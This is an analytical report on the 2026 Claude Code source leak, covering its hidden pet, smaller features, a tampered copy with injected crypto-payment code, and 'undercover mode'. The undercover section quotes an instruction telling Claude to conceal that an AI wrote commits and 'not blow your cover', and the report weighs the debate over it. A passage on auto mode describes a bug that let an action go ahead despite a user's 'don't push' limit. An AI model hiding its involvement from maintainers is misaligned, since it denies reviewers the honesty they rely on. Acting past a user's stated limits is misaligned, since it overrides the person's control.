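1. It adds the fixed text `friend-2026-401` to the end of the ID.
2. It puts the result through a hash function, which turns text into a number. The same text always gives the same number, but changing one character usually gives a completely different one.
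3. It uses that number as the seed, or starting value, for a random number generator called Mulberry32.
4. It uses the generator's output to pick the pet's features.

The "401" probably stands for 1 April, which Americans write as 4/01.

Mulberry32 produces a series of numbers between 0 and 1 that look random, but the seed determines all of them. According to *Claude Code Buddy* (2026), written by a user, the program uses them in a fixed order to set the pet's rarity, species, eyes and hat, then whether it is shiny, and then its scores for five traits.

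Suppose Priya's series begins with 0.72 and 0.40. The first number falls between 0.60 and 0.85, which makes her pet uncommon. The second, multiplied by the 18 species, gives 7.2, which rounds down to 7. The code's list starts at zero, so number 7 is the eighth animal, a penguin. Her series will begin with the same two numbers tomorrow, so she will still have an uncommon penguin.

All users who had not logged in would have shared the ID "anon" and therefore the same pet. Tensaku's *Someone Hid a Creature Generator Inside Claude Code* identifies it as an epic robot with a beanie and @ signs for eyes.

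The program repeats this calculation whenever it needs the pet and never saves the result. According to a comment in the code, this means that "users can't edit their way to a legendary" and that Anthropic can rename a species without breaking anyone's pet. *Claude Code Buddy/Companion* adds that Anthropic could also introduce new species safely, which is doubtful. If the program picks species as in Priya's example, adding a nineteenth animal to the end of the list would give about half of users a different pet.

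### The odds of a shiny legendary

A "shiny" pet has a rainbow shimmer. Each pet has a 1% chance of being shiny, whatever its rarity:

| Rarity | Chance | Chance of a shiny one | Base score for traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 60% | 1 in 167 | 5 |
| Uncommon | 25% | 1 in 400 | 15 |
| Rare | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 25 |
| Epic | 4% | 1 in 2,500 | 35 |
| Legendary | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 50 |

A pet has a 1 in 100 chance of being legendary and a separate 1 in 100 chance of being shiny, so about 100 in a million users would have a shiny legendary pet. If all 18 species are equally likely, the chance of getting a particular one, such as a shiny legendary dragon, is 1 in 180,000.

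The five traits are debugging, patience, chaos, wisdom and snark. Every pet has one strong trait, 50 to 80 points above the base score for its rarity, and one weak trait close to the base. Scores stop at 100, so a legendary pet's best trait is always 100. Ingot, a common penguin, scored 80 for patience, 1 for chaos and 13 for debugging. The scores shaped the pet's personality but did not affect how well Claude wrote code.

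### What the model wrote

The first time a user typed `/buddy`, a model wrote a name and a short personality description for the pet, and the program saved both in a settings file on the user's computer. The code calls the name and description the "soul" and the calculated features the "bones". Ingot's owner expected him to keep his name on any machine with the same account. On a new machine, he would still have been a penguin, but the model would have had to name him again unless the owner copied the settings file.

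The comments came from a separate request. When Claude finished a turn, the program passed the conversation to a function that could return a short remark, which appeared in a speech bubble for about ten seconds. The bubble dimmed for the last three seconds and vanished if the user scrolled. The file containing this function was missing from the source map, so the code does not show which model wrote the remarks or how much of the conversation it received. *Claude Code Buddy/Companion* guesses that it was Haiku, Anthropic's line of small, cheap models.

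The program also had to tell Claude about the pet. Otherwise, if a user typed "Bane, what do you think of this?", Claude might have answered as the cat. The program added a note to the conversation that described Bane as "a separate watcher" and instructed Claude to reply in one line or less when the user spoke to Bane. It put the note there instead of in the system prompt to avoid invalidating the prompt's cached copy, which would have made requests more expensive.

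How well the comments worked is less certain. Bane's owner tested the feature on 1 April for a product-design analysis also titled *Claude Code Buddy* (2026). Bane commented when petted (with the command `/buddy pet`, which also made hearts appear), but made no unprompted comments during an entire session. Three days later, Ingot's owner described unprompted comments, but the only remark he quoted was also a response to petting. Better evidence comes from a user who wrote, after Buddy's removal, that a rabbit named Burrow had "pointed out so many things that Claude and I missed". Anthropic may have turned on unprompted comments after the first day.

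### Pebblecrabs and capybaras

Kuberwastaken's widely read analysis gave a "full species list" of 18 creatures, including Pebblecrab, Dustbunny, Cloudferret, Stormwyrm and Nebulynx. Each species had a fixed rarity. Pebblecrabs were common, for instance, and only the Cosmoshale and the Nebulynx were legendary.

None of these is in the code. The product-design analysis gives the real list in full: four birds (duck, goose, owl and penguin), seven other animals (cat, rabbit, capybara, turtle, axolotl, octopus and snail), and a dragon, a ghost, a robot, a blob, a cactus, a mushroom and a chonk, which is internet slang for a very fat animal. Any of them can have any rarity, so Ingot could be a common penguin and Tensaku's robot could be epic.

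The code stores each animal's name as a series of character codes, and *Claude Code Buddy/Companion* quotes two of them. One is `0x63, 0x61, 0x74`, which spells "cat" in ASCII. The pets that users hatched also fit this list, while Kuberwastaken's list has no penguins or rabbits.

The rest of Kuberwastaken's section on Buddy is mostly right. It gives the correct generator, fixed text and odds for each rarity, all of which anyone could read directly in the code. Only the species names needed decoding. Most likely, a language model helped write the analysis and invented some plausible fantasy animals instead of decoding the names, although a person could have done the same. The list also led to an arithmetic mistake. Kuberwastaken gave the chance of a shiny legendary Nebulynx as 0.01%, but the list has two legendary species that share that chance, so the figure should have been about half as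 much.

Two other lists have different errors. Tensaku has fox, dog and hedgehog in place of duck, goose and blob, but the other 15 names are correct. Tensaku reports finding the generator in the installed program for version 2.1.87, and may have seen an older list or decoded three names wrongly. Claude Buddy Checker's *Claude Code Hidden Features*, a page on a fan site, wrongly includes a phoenix and a "Voidwalker" and puts the chance of a shiny pet at about 5%, about five times the actual rate. The Cynical Nerd's *Check the Basement* names only duck, dragon, axolotl, blob and capybara, all of which are correct.

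A comment in the code explains why Anthropic encoded the animals' names: "One species name collides with a model-codename canary in `excluded-strings.txt`." Anthropic's build process searches the finished program for secret names, so that nobody publishes one by accident. One of the animals almost certainly set off this check, most likely the capybara, since Capybara was also the codename of an unreleased model. Encoding the animal's name avoided the false alarm while letting the search still look for the real codename elsewhere. Anthropic's engineers encoded all 18 names, perhaps so that the capybara would not stand out. Kuberwastaken and Ingot's owner both thought instead that the encoding was meant to stop people finding the pet with a text search.

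### Released for 1 April

The leaked code had two date checks. The first covered a teaser period from 1 to 7 April, when anyone without a pet would see `/buddy` in rainbow letters for 15 seconds when they started the program. This check used the date on the user's computer, so the teaser would begin at midnight in New Zealand and reach California most of a day later. According to a comment in the code, this would keep people talking about it on Twitter longer and spread out the requests for names and personalities.

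The second check controlled whether the command itself worked. As quoted in *Claude Code Buddy/Companion*, it tests for a month number of 3 or more in 2026, and 3 means April because JavaScript numbers months from zero. The launch therefore had the same start date as the teaser, and no end date. Kuberwastaken reported that the check set the full launch for May, and both the product-design analysis and The Cynical Nerd gave the same month. Forgetting that the numbering starts from zero would give March, so it doesn't explain the May date.

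Buddy was behind a compile-time flag, so version 2.1.88 did not contain the pet. Anthropic released it in version 2.1.89, whose changelog ends with "`/buddy` is here for April 1st — hatch a small creature that watches you code". Anthropic's *Week 14 · March 30* (2026), a weekly summary of new features, also lists it, with "April 1st" in brackets. Ingot's owner wrote that `/buddy` went live a week after the leak, but this cannot be right, because the article came out on 4 April.

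Ingot's owner reports that the pet required at least a Pro subscription. *Claude Code Buddy/Companion* says Anthropic told users that the pet did not count toward their usage limits.

A user soon asked on GitHub for ways to customize pets and earn rewards. The request got 121 votes, and someone else built a working prototype in which pets evolved through five stages. Some users disliked the name the model had chosen for their pet and had no command to change it. Others thought it was a bad time to release a toy because customers were already unhappy about costs and usage limits.

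### Removed a week later

Users who updated to version 2.1.97 and typed `/buddy` got the error "Unknown skill: buddy". Claude Buddy Checker's *Where Did Your Claude Buddy Go?* (2026) dates Buddy's removal to 9 April, but another page on the same site gives 10 April. Anthropic's changelog dates that version to 8 April and does not mention Buddy.

AI Productivity's *Claude Code v2.1.97 Quietly Drops Buddy Mode Feature* quotes a changelog entry that begins "REMOVED: System Prompt: Buddy Mode". The official changelog has no such entry. The line seems to come from a third-party list of changes to Claude Code's prompts, which would still be decent evidence that the prompt was removed.

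Within two days, users had opened several issues on GitHub. One was a bug report from somebody who assumed the removal was an accident. Another was titled "Bring Back /buddy: 511 Reasons Why". The fan site says that 511 developers signed it, but that number may come from the title, where it refers to reasons. A third user mourned a "chick" named Wobbleaux, presumably a duck, that had kept him company while he worked at two in the morning.

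The fan site gives conflicting accounts of Anthropic's response. Claude Buddy Checker's *How to Keep Your Claude Buddy Forever* (2026), from 12 April, says Anthropic confirmed that Buddy was an April Fools' feature and closed issues as "not planned". It quotes nobody from the company, so the claim of confirmation is weak. Nine days later, the site said the issues were still open and Anthropic had not commented on whether Buddy would return. The two pages mostly discuss different issues, so Anthropic could have closed some and left others open.

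The simplest explanation for the removal is still that the pet was a limited-time joke. Anthropic had announced it "for April 1st", and version 2.1.97 came out the day after the teaser period ended. The missing end date is evidence against this explanation, because Anthropic could have added one with a single line of code if it had always meant to remove the pet after a week. The fan site suggested that business customers may have found the pet unprofessional, but gave no evidence.

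Some users blamed the pets' removal on the cost of their comments. *Claude Code Buddy/Companion* estimated that each comment cost about a hundredth of a cent, although its own assumptions about prices and length give two or three times that. At the higher figure, a million users who each got 100 comments a day would cost Anthropic $20,000 to $30,000 a day. That is a large expense for a joke feature, but few users would have seen so many comments, and Anthropic could have made the pets comment less often instead of removing them.

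Fans rebuilt the pet as a separate program that connects to Claude Code. According to the fan site, the project had seven contributors within two days. The site's promise that no update from Anthropic could ever break the pet is too optimistic, since Anthropic controls Claude Code.

The rebuilt pets might not all be the right animals, either. The fan site calculates them with a hash function called FNV-1a, but Ingot's owner says the released program could use a faster one, which gives different numbers. The site's instructions for saving a pet's name were to copy a file called `soul.json`, but according to both analyses of the code, the name was in Claude Code's general settings.

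In a guide for users who had lost their pets, Claude Buddy Checker reported that Anthropic had not said publicly whether it would bring Buddy back, and advised them to assume the pet was gone for good.

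## Voice, workflows, payments and other smaller finds

The April lists of hidden features included several smaller items, most of which were already public. Customers could dictate to Claude Code, schedule jobs and control a session from a phone before the leak. Anthropic had announced computer use and automatic approval about a week before the leak. The most surprising item, a system for paying with cryptocurrency, was probably never in Anthropic's code.

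| Item | Status on 31 March 2026 | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice input | Public by 5 March | Public; Anthropic was still fixing bugs in April |
| Remote control | Research preview since late February | Research preview on all plans |
| Computer use | Research preview since 23 March | No general release in Anthropic's notes up to 6 November |
| Automatic approval | Research preview since the week of 23 March | The default for some accounts by August |
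| Scheduled jobs | Public since 7 March | Public; Anthropic changed them again on 6 November |
| Workflow scripts | Unreleased | Released on 28 May as dynamic workflows |
| Built-in web browser | Unreleased, but Claude Code could control Chrome | No announced release under the leaked name |
| Cryptocurrency payments | Probably not in Anthropic's code | No announced release |

### Why public features looked unreleased

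Kuberwastaken lists `VOICE_MODE`, `BRIDGE_MODE` (remote control) and `TRANSCRIPT_CLASSIFIER` (automatic approval) among the compile-time flags and says the build removes the code behind such flags from the public program. The build did remove the Kairos code, but it must have kept the code for these three features, because customers were using them.

A test such as `feature('VOICE_MODE')` looks the same in the source code whether Bun later replaces it with "true" or "false", so a reader has to check the finished program or Anthropic's changelog to find out which. Comments can also mislead, as the one saying that only staff builds could reach the voice code must have been out of date by 31 March.

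### Voice input

To dictate a prompt, the user holds down a key while speaking, and the text appears at the cursor when they release it. Context Studios' *Claude Code March 2026 Upgrade* (2026) dates the feature's announcement to 3 March. Two days later, Anthropic's changelog recorded support for ten more languages, for a total of 20. On 10 March, Anthropic improved recognition of repository names and programming terms such as "OAuth" and "JSON".

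The default key is the space bar, which caused trouble because people also need it for typing. One bug left the space bar unresponsive for up to three seconds after the user finished speaking, and another put dozens of spaces into the prompt. Since 7 March, users have been able to choose a different key. Several other fixes concern dropped connections to a server, so Claude Code probably doesn't transcribe speech on the user's machine.

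### Remote control

Remote control lets someone continue a Claude Code session from a phone or another browser. Anthropic added the command for it on 24 February and gave more users access the next day. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Remote Control feature brings Claude Code to mobile devices* reported that it was a research preview for Max users.

The session still runs on the user's computer. Priya could start the shop's tests at the office and approve Claude's next command from the train, but the office computer would have to stay on.

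Kuberwastaken found three settings in the code, `single-session`, `same-dir` and `worktree`. They apparently let the computer offer one session, several in the same folder, or several that each have their own copy of the project. The code also contained tokens for identifying trusted devices, which do seem to have been unreleased. On 25 June, Anthropic began letting administrators require members to verify a device before they could view or steer a session from it. Without such a check, someone who took over a member's account could run commands on that member's computer.

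Customers also got one of the Kairos tools through remote control. Since 15 April, Claude has been able to send notifications to the user's phone if remote control is on and the user has chosen "Push when Claude decides".

According to Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control*, Remote Control is a research preview on every plan, and Team and Enterprise administrators have to turn it on. On 9 November, Anthropic stopped connected phones and browsers from moving a session to a different folder.

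### Computer use, or "Chicago"

Kuberwastaken found code under the name "Chicago" for computer use, which lets Claude operate other programs. The code takes screenshots, controls the mouse and keyboard, and converts positions in a screenshot into positions on the screen. For example, if the program shrinks a 2,560-pixel-wide screen to a 1,280-pixel-wide picture, a click 400 pixels from the left edge of the picture has to land 800 pixels from the left edge of the screen.

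The code limited the feature to Pro and Max subscribers and Anthropic's staff. The same two plans got the research preview on 23 March, so the leak added little except the codename. On 26 March, Anthropic fixed a problem with multiple monitors.

VentureBeat reported that the preview worked only on Macs and that Claude used the screen as a last resort, because clicking through a program is slower and causes more mistakes. Claude first looked for a connector to the service it needed, then tried the Chrome browser. It asked for permission before using each program, but it worked on the user's actual desktop, so a wrong click could do real damage.

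VentureBeat also says that computer use worked about half the time in early tests. That figure comes from a review by John Voorhees of MacStories, who was testing Dispatch, a way to give Claude tasks from a phone. Some of the failures had little to do with controlling the screen, such as an authorization error that kept Claude from listing his Todoist tasks. This makes the review weak evidence about how well Claude could click and type.

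### Automatic approval

Claude Code normally asks the user before it runs a command that could change something. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether the command can run. According to Anthropic, safe edits and commands run without interruption, while the classifier blocks anything destructive or suspicious and the user is told. If Claude tried to run a user's tests and then delete a folder of customer records, the classifier should allow the tests and block the deletion.

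Kuberwastaken called this "AFK mode" (away from keyboard) and listed its label, `afk-mode`, as unreleased. Claude Code sends this label to Anthropic's servers. AFK mode was probably an early name for auto mode, which Anthropic introduced as a research preview in its notes for 23–27 March. Auto mode does not require the user to be away.

*The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* says auto mode became public between versions 2.1.88 and 2.1.91, but Anthropic's notes show that some customers had it before the leak. Auto mode therefore isn't an example of a heavily used flag that predicted a later release.

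The early classifier could miss what the user wanted. On 1 April, Anthropic fixed a bug in which auto mode ignored a user's limits, such as "don't push", if it would otherwise have allowed the action. Pushing, or uploading, a finished change is usually harmless, but not if the user has just told Claude to wait until they have read it.

On 16 April, auto mode became available to Max subscribers using Opus 4.7. A bug fix in Anthropic's changelog for version 2.1.251 shows that, by late August, some accounts started in it by default. Anthropic has moved much of the checking of actions to its servers. Since 6 November, if a user has turned off usage statistics and the server can't check an action, Claude Code asks the user or refuses. Before that, it could use the classifier inside the program instead.

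### Scheduled jobs

The leaked code had tools for creating, listing and deleting scheduled jobs, and another for starting agents remotely. The scheduling tools have "cron" in their names, after the Unix program that runs commands at set times, and customers had been able to use them since 7 March, when Anthropic added the `/loop` command. For example, `/loop 5m check the deploy` makes Claude check every five minutes whether a new version of a project has gone live.

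These jobs belonged to one session, so they stopped when the user closed it. From 15 April, Claude Code restored any unexpired jobs when the user reopened the session. Routines, released on 14 April, did not need an open session.

On 13 April, Anthropic made `/proactive` a second name for `/loop`. `PROACTIVE` was one of the two flags that loaded the Kairos tick loop. By November, `/loop` had a "self-paced" version in which Claude schedules its own next turn, much as it chose how long to sleep in Kairos.

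The shared name and similar timing suggest that at least part of the Kairos loop reached customers through `/loop`. This evidence is stronger than any linking Kairos to Claude Tag or Claude Duet. The main difference is that `/loop` users tell Claude what to do on each turn, while Kairos also looked for work on its own.

### Workflow scripts

Kuberwastaken lists a `WORKFLOW_SCRIPTS` flag and a tool that runs workflow scripts, but doesn't describe what a script could contain. Anthropic launched dynamic workflows about eight weeks after the leak, making this the clearest case among the smaller finds of an unreleased feature that later came out.

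Anthropic had already mentioned workflows once in public, in its 26 March changelog, which lists a fix for "workflow subagents" that failed when a session required answers in a particular format. Either some users outside the company had an early version, or somebody included an internal fix in the public notes.

By late August, the public version of Claude Code had a Workflow tool that could run a script from a file. Version 2.1.251 fixed a bug that let the tool read a script from outside the permitted folders before Claude Code checked permissions.

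### The built-in web browser

There is little evidence for a built-in browser. Kuberwastaken lists `WebBrowserTool` next to the tools for fetching pages and searching the web, and describes all three only as "Web access". The list does not include the flag that controlled `WebBrowserTool`.

A fetching tool retrieves a page's text. A full browser also runs the page's code, so Claude could fill in the checkout form on Priya's shop and see whether the "Pay" button works. Claude Code could already do this through a Chrome extension, which Anthropic connected to it on 18 December 2025. Claude could also read the browser's error messages and fix the code that caused them.

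A built-in browser would have been most useful on a server, where the user's copy of Chrome isn't available to control. By 4 November, Claude Code's cloud sessions included Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on. Anthropic didn't say in its changelog entry whether this was related to the leaked tool.

### Cryptocurrency payments

Alex Finn claimed on X to have found evidence of a crypto-based system that could let agents make payments on their own. Engadget repeated the claim but did not quote any code.

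He had most likely read an altered copy. The evidence comes from a GitHub user, knowlen, in *Warning*, a report that compares a copy of the code labeled "codeaashu" with a clean one. The two copies had 1,902 files in common. Of these, 1,898 differed only in blank lines or leftover source-map comments. The other four contained new code, all of it for a payment system called x402:

- a new x402 command
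- a summary of payments in the display of a session's costs
- a payment handler for requests to the model
- a step that pays and tries again when a website asks for money

x402 is a real system, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched with others in May 2025. This Week in Fintech explains that it uses code 402, "Payment Required", from the standard list of replies a web server can give. Suppose an agent asks a server for a weather forecast that costs one cent. The server replies with code 402, the price and the terms, and the agent pays from its own cryptocurrency wallet to get the forecast.

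Someone probably added the payment code to codeaashu's copy, rather than removing it from the clean one. The codeaashu copy had 38 extra files, including a web server, for a total of 1,940, while Vibehackers counted only 1,906 source files in the leak. The payment handler also had its own on/off check, `isX402Enabled()`, instead of one of Anthropic's usual flags. Kuberwastaken's long lists of tools and flags don't include a payment system.

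knowlen's report has no date and doesn't mention Finn, so it can't prove which copy he read. It does show that a reader could have found x402 code in a supposed copy of Claude Code without Anthropic having written any of it.

knowlen called the change an "injection", which suggests an attack, but the comparison contains no evidence of theft. Someone may simply have wanted to add payments to their own copy. Still, anyone who ran that copy with payments turned on and a wallet connected would have been trusting a stranger's code with their money.

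Users can now add x402 to the real Claude Code. Cloudflare's *Pay from coding tools* explains how to do it with a hook, a script that Claude Code runs automatically at a certain point. When a website replies with code 402, the script can pay and repeat the request. This is Cloudflare's addition and is not evidence that Anthropic had planned to support x402.

Anthropic's own products have been more cautious about money. When computer use launched, eight days before the leak, it blocked cryptocurrency and investment programs by default. On 5 November, Anthropic released a beta called Personal Finance, which lets subscribers in the United States link their bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts to Claude. They can view their balances and ask questions about their spending, but the release note doesn't mention letting Claude pay for anything.

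## Undercover mode and the names of unreleased models

Undercover mode, unlike the cryptocurrency payments, was certainly in Anthropic's code. When Anthropic employees use Claude Code on public software projects, the mode keeps the company's internal names and any sign of AI involvement out of what Claude writes. The instruction for the mode also mentions two model versions that were not public in March, which many commentators took for a release plan.

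### When it switched on

*source dump of claude code* reproduces all 89 lines of the leaked file. All of the code depends on the staff-only check, so the public program contains only empty versions of its functions.

For employees, the mode is on unless the program has confirmed that they are working in one of Anthropic's private repositories. When Claude Code starts, it looks up the web address of the project's shared copy and compares it with a built-in list. *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, an analysis of the feature, estimates that the list has 20 to 30 entries and gives four possible results:

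| Result | Situation | Undercover mode |
|---|---|---|
| `internal` | The address is on the list | Off |
| `external` | The project has some other address | On |
| `none` | The folder has no such address | On |
| `null` | The check has not finished | On |

Anthropic listed its private repositories one by one because its GitHub account also holds public ones, including the one where users report problems with Claude Code. The third row covers cases such as when an engineer reproduces a crash in a temporary folder. That folder belongs to no project, but Claude could still upload code from it to a public project.

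Employees can force the mode on by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_UNDERCOVER=1`, even in a private repository, but they cannot force it off. A comment in the file gives the reason: "if we're not confident we're in an internal repo, we stay undercover."

This makes sense for protecting secrets. If the mode is on by mistake, a change lacks a line crediting Claude, which somebody can add later, but if it is off by mistake, a codename may end up in a public project's history and be copied before Anthropic notices. An employee who wanted to avoid the mode could presumably have used the public version of Claude Code.

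The first time undercover mode turned on automatically, Claude Code showed employees a notice explaining it.

### What it removed

Suppose Tomas, an engineer at Anthropic, uses Claude Code to fix a bug in an open-source library. Normally, Claude Code would add "Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 4.6" to the commit and "Generated with Claude Code" to the pull request. It could also add statistics such as "93% 3-shotted by claude-opus-4-6", which presumably means Claude wrote 93% of the change and needed three prompts.

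In undercover mode, the program leaves out all these lines, whatever Tomas has chosen in his settings. The library's maintainers see a change called "Fix wrong month in leap years", with Tomas as its only author.

The program also removes the model's name and version from the system prompt, so that Claude has less to reveal. *Claude Code's Undercover Mode* reports that this works in practice but describes no test. Claude may have learned its own name in training anyway.

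Finally, the program gives Claude an instruction that begins "You are operating UNDERCOVER" and includes the sentence "Do not blow your cover." It forbids seven things in commit messages and pull requests:

- internal codenames for models
- version numbers of unreleased models
- names of internal repositories and projects
- internal tools, Slack channels and short links
- the phrase "Claude Code" or any mention that Claude is an AI
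- any hint of which model or version it is
- "Co-Authored-By" lines or any other credit

Claude should instead write "as a human developer would" and describe only what the change does. The instruction includes three good examples, such as "Add support for custom key bindings", and four bad ones.

*Claude Code's Undercover Mode* argues that the bad examples almost certainly come from real incidents. That seems unlikely for three of them, which closely match the credit lines and statistics that Claude Code writes automatically. Only the fourth, "Fix bug found while testing with Claude Capybara", looks like something a person or a model might have let slip. (Capybara is the codename linked to Anthropic's Mythos model.)

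The instruction also partly defeats its own purpose. It gives Claude two codenames that it might not otherwise have known, and one of the bad examples contains the words "Claude Opus 4.6", which the program had just removed from the system prompt.

### Hidden authorship or protected names

The argument over undercover mode started on the day of the leak. The user treexs listed it alongside the virtual pet and described it as removing Anthropic's internal information from employees' open-source work. Another user replied that the pet was adorable but undercover mode was unethical.

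Kim's widely discussed analysis, *The Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), mentioned undercover mode in its headline. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* quotes the main objection. Kim thought it reasonable to hide codenames but wrote that "having the AI actively pretend to be human is a different thing."

Many programmers on Hacker News agreed. mzajc quoted the ban on mentioning AI and was especially worried that Anthropic had written it for public repositories. christinetyip called the removal of signs of AI "a pretty meaningful shift". One commenter proposed that open-source projects ban all submissions from Anthropic's employees.

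Others thought this was an overreaction. giancarlostoro wrote that the purpose was simply to avoid leaking codenames, project names and file names, and peacebeard pointed out that most of the file is about internal information. hombre_fatal added that any customer can already turn off the line that credits Claude.

The wording gives each side some support. According to the comment at the top of the file, the program removes credit lines "to avoid leaking internal model codenames, project names, or other Anthropic-internal information". The first four prohibitions clearly serve that purpose, and so does the sixth when an employee is testing an unreleased model.

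But Anthropic advertises Claude Code by name, and Opus 4.6 had been public since 5 February, so removing those names from a commit protects no secret. Credit lines did not have to reveal unreleased models either, because Claude Code already substitutes a public model's name when it doesn't recognize the current one. A plain "Co-Authored-By: Claude" would have been more accurate than the substituted name and equally safe.

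The defenders are therefore probably right about why Anthropic built the mode. A blanket ban on the model mentioning itself may just have been the easiest rule to write, since it also prevents the model from naming an unreleased version. But the critics are right about what the mode does, because the maintainers of the date library still don't know that Claude wrote most of Tomas's fix.

The instruction does not tell Claude to claim that a person wrote the code, and it covers only commit messages and pull requests. In another Hacker News comment, a critic asked whether Claude would still admit to being a language model while the instruction was active. The wording leaves this unclear, because "Do not blow your cover" could lead Claude to dodge the question if a maintainer asked. Anyone could have tested this by giving Claude the leaked text, but the people arguing about it don't seem to have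 done so.

### Two suspected motives

Some open-source projects refuse code written by AI, and The Register suggested in *Claude Code source leak reveals how much info Anthropic can hoover up* that Anthropic may instead have wanted its employees to get around those bans.

The file does not mention such bans. The mode is also on in Anthropic's own public repositories and in temporary folders, where there is no ban. Still, if the date library did ban AI code, nothing in Tomas's change would show that it broke the rule. The instruction applies only to Claude, so Tomas could tell the maintainers himself if he thought of it.

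*Inside Claude Code* suggested that undercover mode may help Anthropic test advanced models, and the Hacker News user nateoda suspected the company of using open-source reviewers for evaluations without their knowledge. An employee could have used an unreleased model on a public project without the maintainers finding out. But nothing in the file records whether maintainers accept a change, and an organized experiment would need that information.

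### The setting that customers have

hombre_fatal was right about the setting. Customers can make the text for commits and pull requests empty under `attribution` in Claude Code's settings file, and Claude then leaves no credit line. otterley pointed out that they can also write their own instruction to the same effect. Hiding Claude's involvement was therefore not a special power that Anthropic had kept for itself.

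Claude Code credits Claude in customers' commits by default, though customers can change the setting. It omits the credit from Anthropic employees' commits to public projects, and employees can't change that in the settings.

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) used the default credit line to find 7,786,771 commits made by 185,517 people with Claude Code over 13 months. Such counts miss undercover commits. Anthropic probably has too few employees to change the totals much, but a maintainer looking at a single pull request loses the easiest clue that Claude Code was used.

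The other clues are weak. *AgenTag* (2026) tested whether software could identify from a pull request's style which coding agent had written it. For Claude Code, the software's F1 score was 0.446 with all self-identification removed and 0.717 with everything left in. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the software misses an agent's work or credits the agent with someone else's.

Part of that difference is circular, because credit lines were used to identify Claude Code's pull requests for the dataset. The test also compared agents with one another, so it doesn't show how well anyone could distinguish Claude from a person. Claude Code's most recognizable habit was writing highly structured commit messages, but in undercover mode it is instructed to write short, plain ones.

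Some users doubted that maintainers needed to know. One, manbitesdog, wrote that a project's history should record who is responsible for a change, and asked whether programmers should also credit the tools that check their code for mistakes. Another asked why the origin of a change should matter if a person and an AI would have written the same lines.

The best reply was that a reviewer has to decide how skeptical to be, and the code alone may not show whether a programmer checked Claude's work carefully or barely looked at it. A line crediting Claude doesn't show this either, but it gives the maintainer a reason to ask.

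Anthropic does not appear to have answered the criticism. It did not respond when Scientific American asked for comment, and its statement about the leak covered only the packaging mistake. Its release notes up to 6 November don't mention undercover mode, but release notes normally omit internal tools. Anthropic may have rewritten the instruction since March, but outsiders can't check, because the public program has never contained it.

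### Version numbers in a warning

The second item on the forbidden list reads, in full, "Unreleased model version numbers (e.g., opus-4-7, sonnet-4-8)". At the time of the leak, the newest Opus and Sonnet models were both version 4.6.

Kuberwastaken listed both numbers under "Upcoming Models" on the day of the leak. Techzine's *Claude Code leak exposes many of Anthropic’s secrets* called them "future Claude releases" that did not seem ready yet. *Internal Model Codenames*, a page in an online course about Claude Code, listed both as "confirmed in development", citing the forbidden list as evidence.

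Axios and others were already treating the leaked features as a roadmap, and two version numbers that Anthropic wanted to hide seemed to be part of it.

Two decent arguments support this reading. The line above gives Capybara as an example of a codename, and Capybara was a real secret, so whoever wrote the list was willing to include real secrets. The number 4.8 is also a slightly odd choice for Sonnet, since somebody inventing an example would more naturally have used the next version number, 4.7.

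But the numbers follow "e.g.", and an example only has to show Claude what an unreleased version number looks like. The writer could have made up both, and may have varied the second so that Claude wouldn't think the rule covered only 4.7. The list also isn't very precise. It gives Tengu as a model codename and an animal, but Tengu is the internal name for Claude Code, and a tengu is a creature from Japanese folklore.

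### What Anthropic released

Anthropic launched Opus 4.7 on 16 April, 16 days after the leak. The model must have existed by 31 March, so commentators were right that it was on the way. Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May.

Anthropic did not release a Sonnet 4.8. Its release notes go from Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February to Sonnet 5 on 30 June, and then to Sonnet 5.5 in September. Anthropic may have had a model by that name and then dropped or renamed it, but only one of the two model names on the list matched a release.

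The correct one was also easy to guess. Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. Someone who had never heard of the leak could have continued the numbering, assumed the same interval, and predicted Opus 4.7 for 19 April, three days after its actual release. A single interval is a poor basis for a forecast, so the date would have been close partly by luck, but guessing the name required no inside information.

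Hacker News user hombre_fatal, defending undercover mode, mentioned leaks about an "unreleased model opus-4-8", apparently mixing up the two examples in the instruction. Opus 4.8 was not in the instruction, but it came out eight weeks later.

The Information reported in mid-April that Opus 4.7 would launch within days. That report was much better evidence than the example because it was about a launch.

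### Fennec and Numbat

Two other animal names appear in the code. One is Fennec, a small desert fox, which is part of the name of a function, `migrateFennecToOpus`. Functions of this kind run after an update and replace outdated names in a user's settings. According to a guide on Mintlify, a software documentation host, this one changes `fennec-latest` and `fennec-fast-latest` to the current Opus equivalents, and only in builds for Anthropic's staff.

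Fennec was therefore an old name. Employees had apparently used the model under that codename before Anthropic released it as an Opus, and the function then updated their settings. Engineer's Codex reports speculation that the model was Opus 4.6, and *Internal Model Codenames* repeats this as fact. Opus 4.6 is plausible because it was the current Opus in March, but the function's name does not include a version.

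The evidence for Numbat, named after an Australian marsupial, is much stronger than an example in a warning. Engineer's Codex quotes a comment, labeled as a task for a model launch, that reads "Remove this section when we launch numbat". An engineer had left a reminder to change the program when the model came out, which makes sense only if Anthropic meant to release it.

Engineer's Codex also claims that the comment contains an "announced launch window", but the quoted text has no date and doesn't link Numbat to a public name. Opus 4.7 is an obvious candidate because it was the first model in Anthropic's release notes after the leak. Numbat could also have been Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 or a model that Anthropic never released.

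| Name in the code | Where it appears | How commentators read it | What Anthropic released |
|---|---|---|---|
| `opus-4-7` | An example in the undercover instruction | An upcoming model | Opus 4.7, on 16 April |
| `sonnet-4-8` | The same example | An upcoming model | No Sonnet 4.8; Sonnet 5 came out on 30 June |
| Fennec | A function that updates employees' settings | A codename for Opus, perhaps 4.6 | Probably an Opus model that was already public |
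| Numbat | A reminder for a model launch | An upcoming model | Unknown |

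## Did Opus 4.6 change?

Anthropic changed how Claude Code used Opus 4.6 several times in early 2026, and some of those changes made its work worse. There is no good evidence that the company changed the model itself. Users had been complaining since early March, weeks before the source code leaked, and lists of leaks published in April included their complaints mainly because of the timing.

### The complaint in mid-April

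In its article on "Claude Builder", Geeky Gadgets reported that developers had found Opus 4.6 less accurate and worse at reasoning than before. The suspected causes it mentioned were a silent update and a transfer of resources to Opus 4.7, which came out on 16 April. VentureBeat found similar accusations on GitHub, X and Reddit, where some users complained of "AI shrinkflation", or paying the same price for a weaker product.

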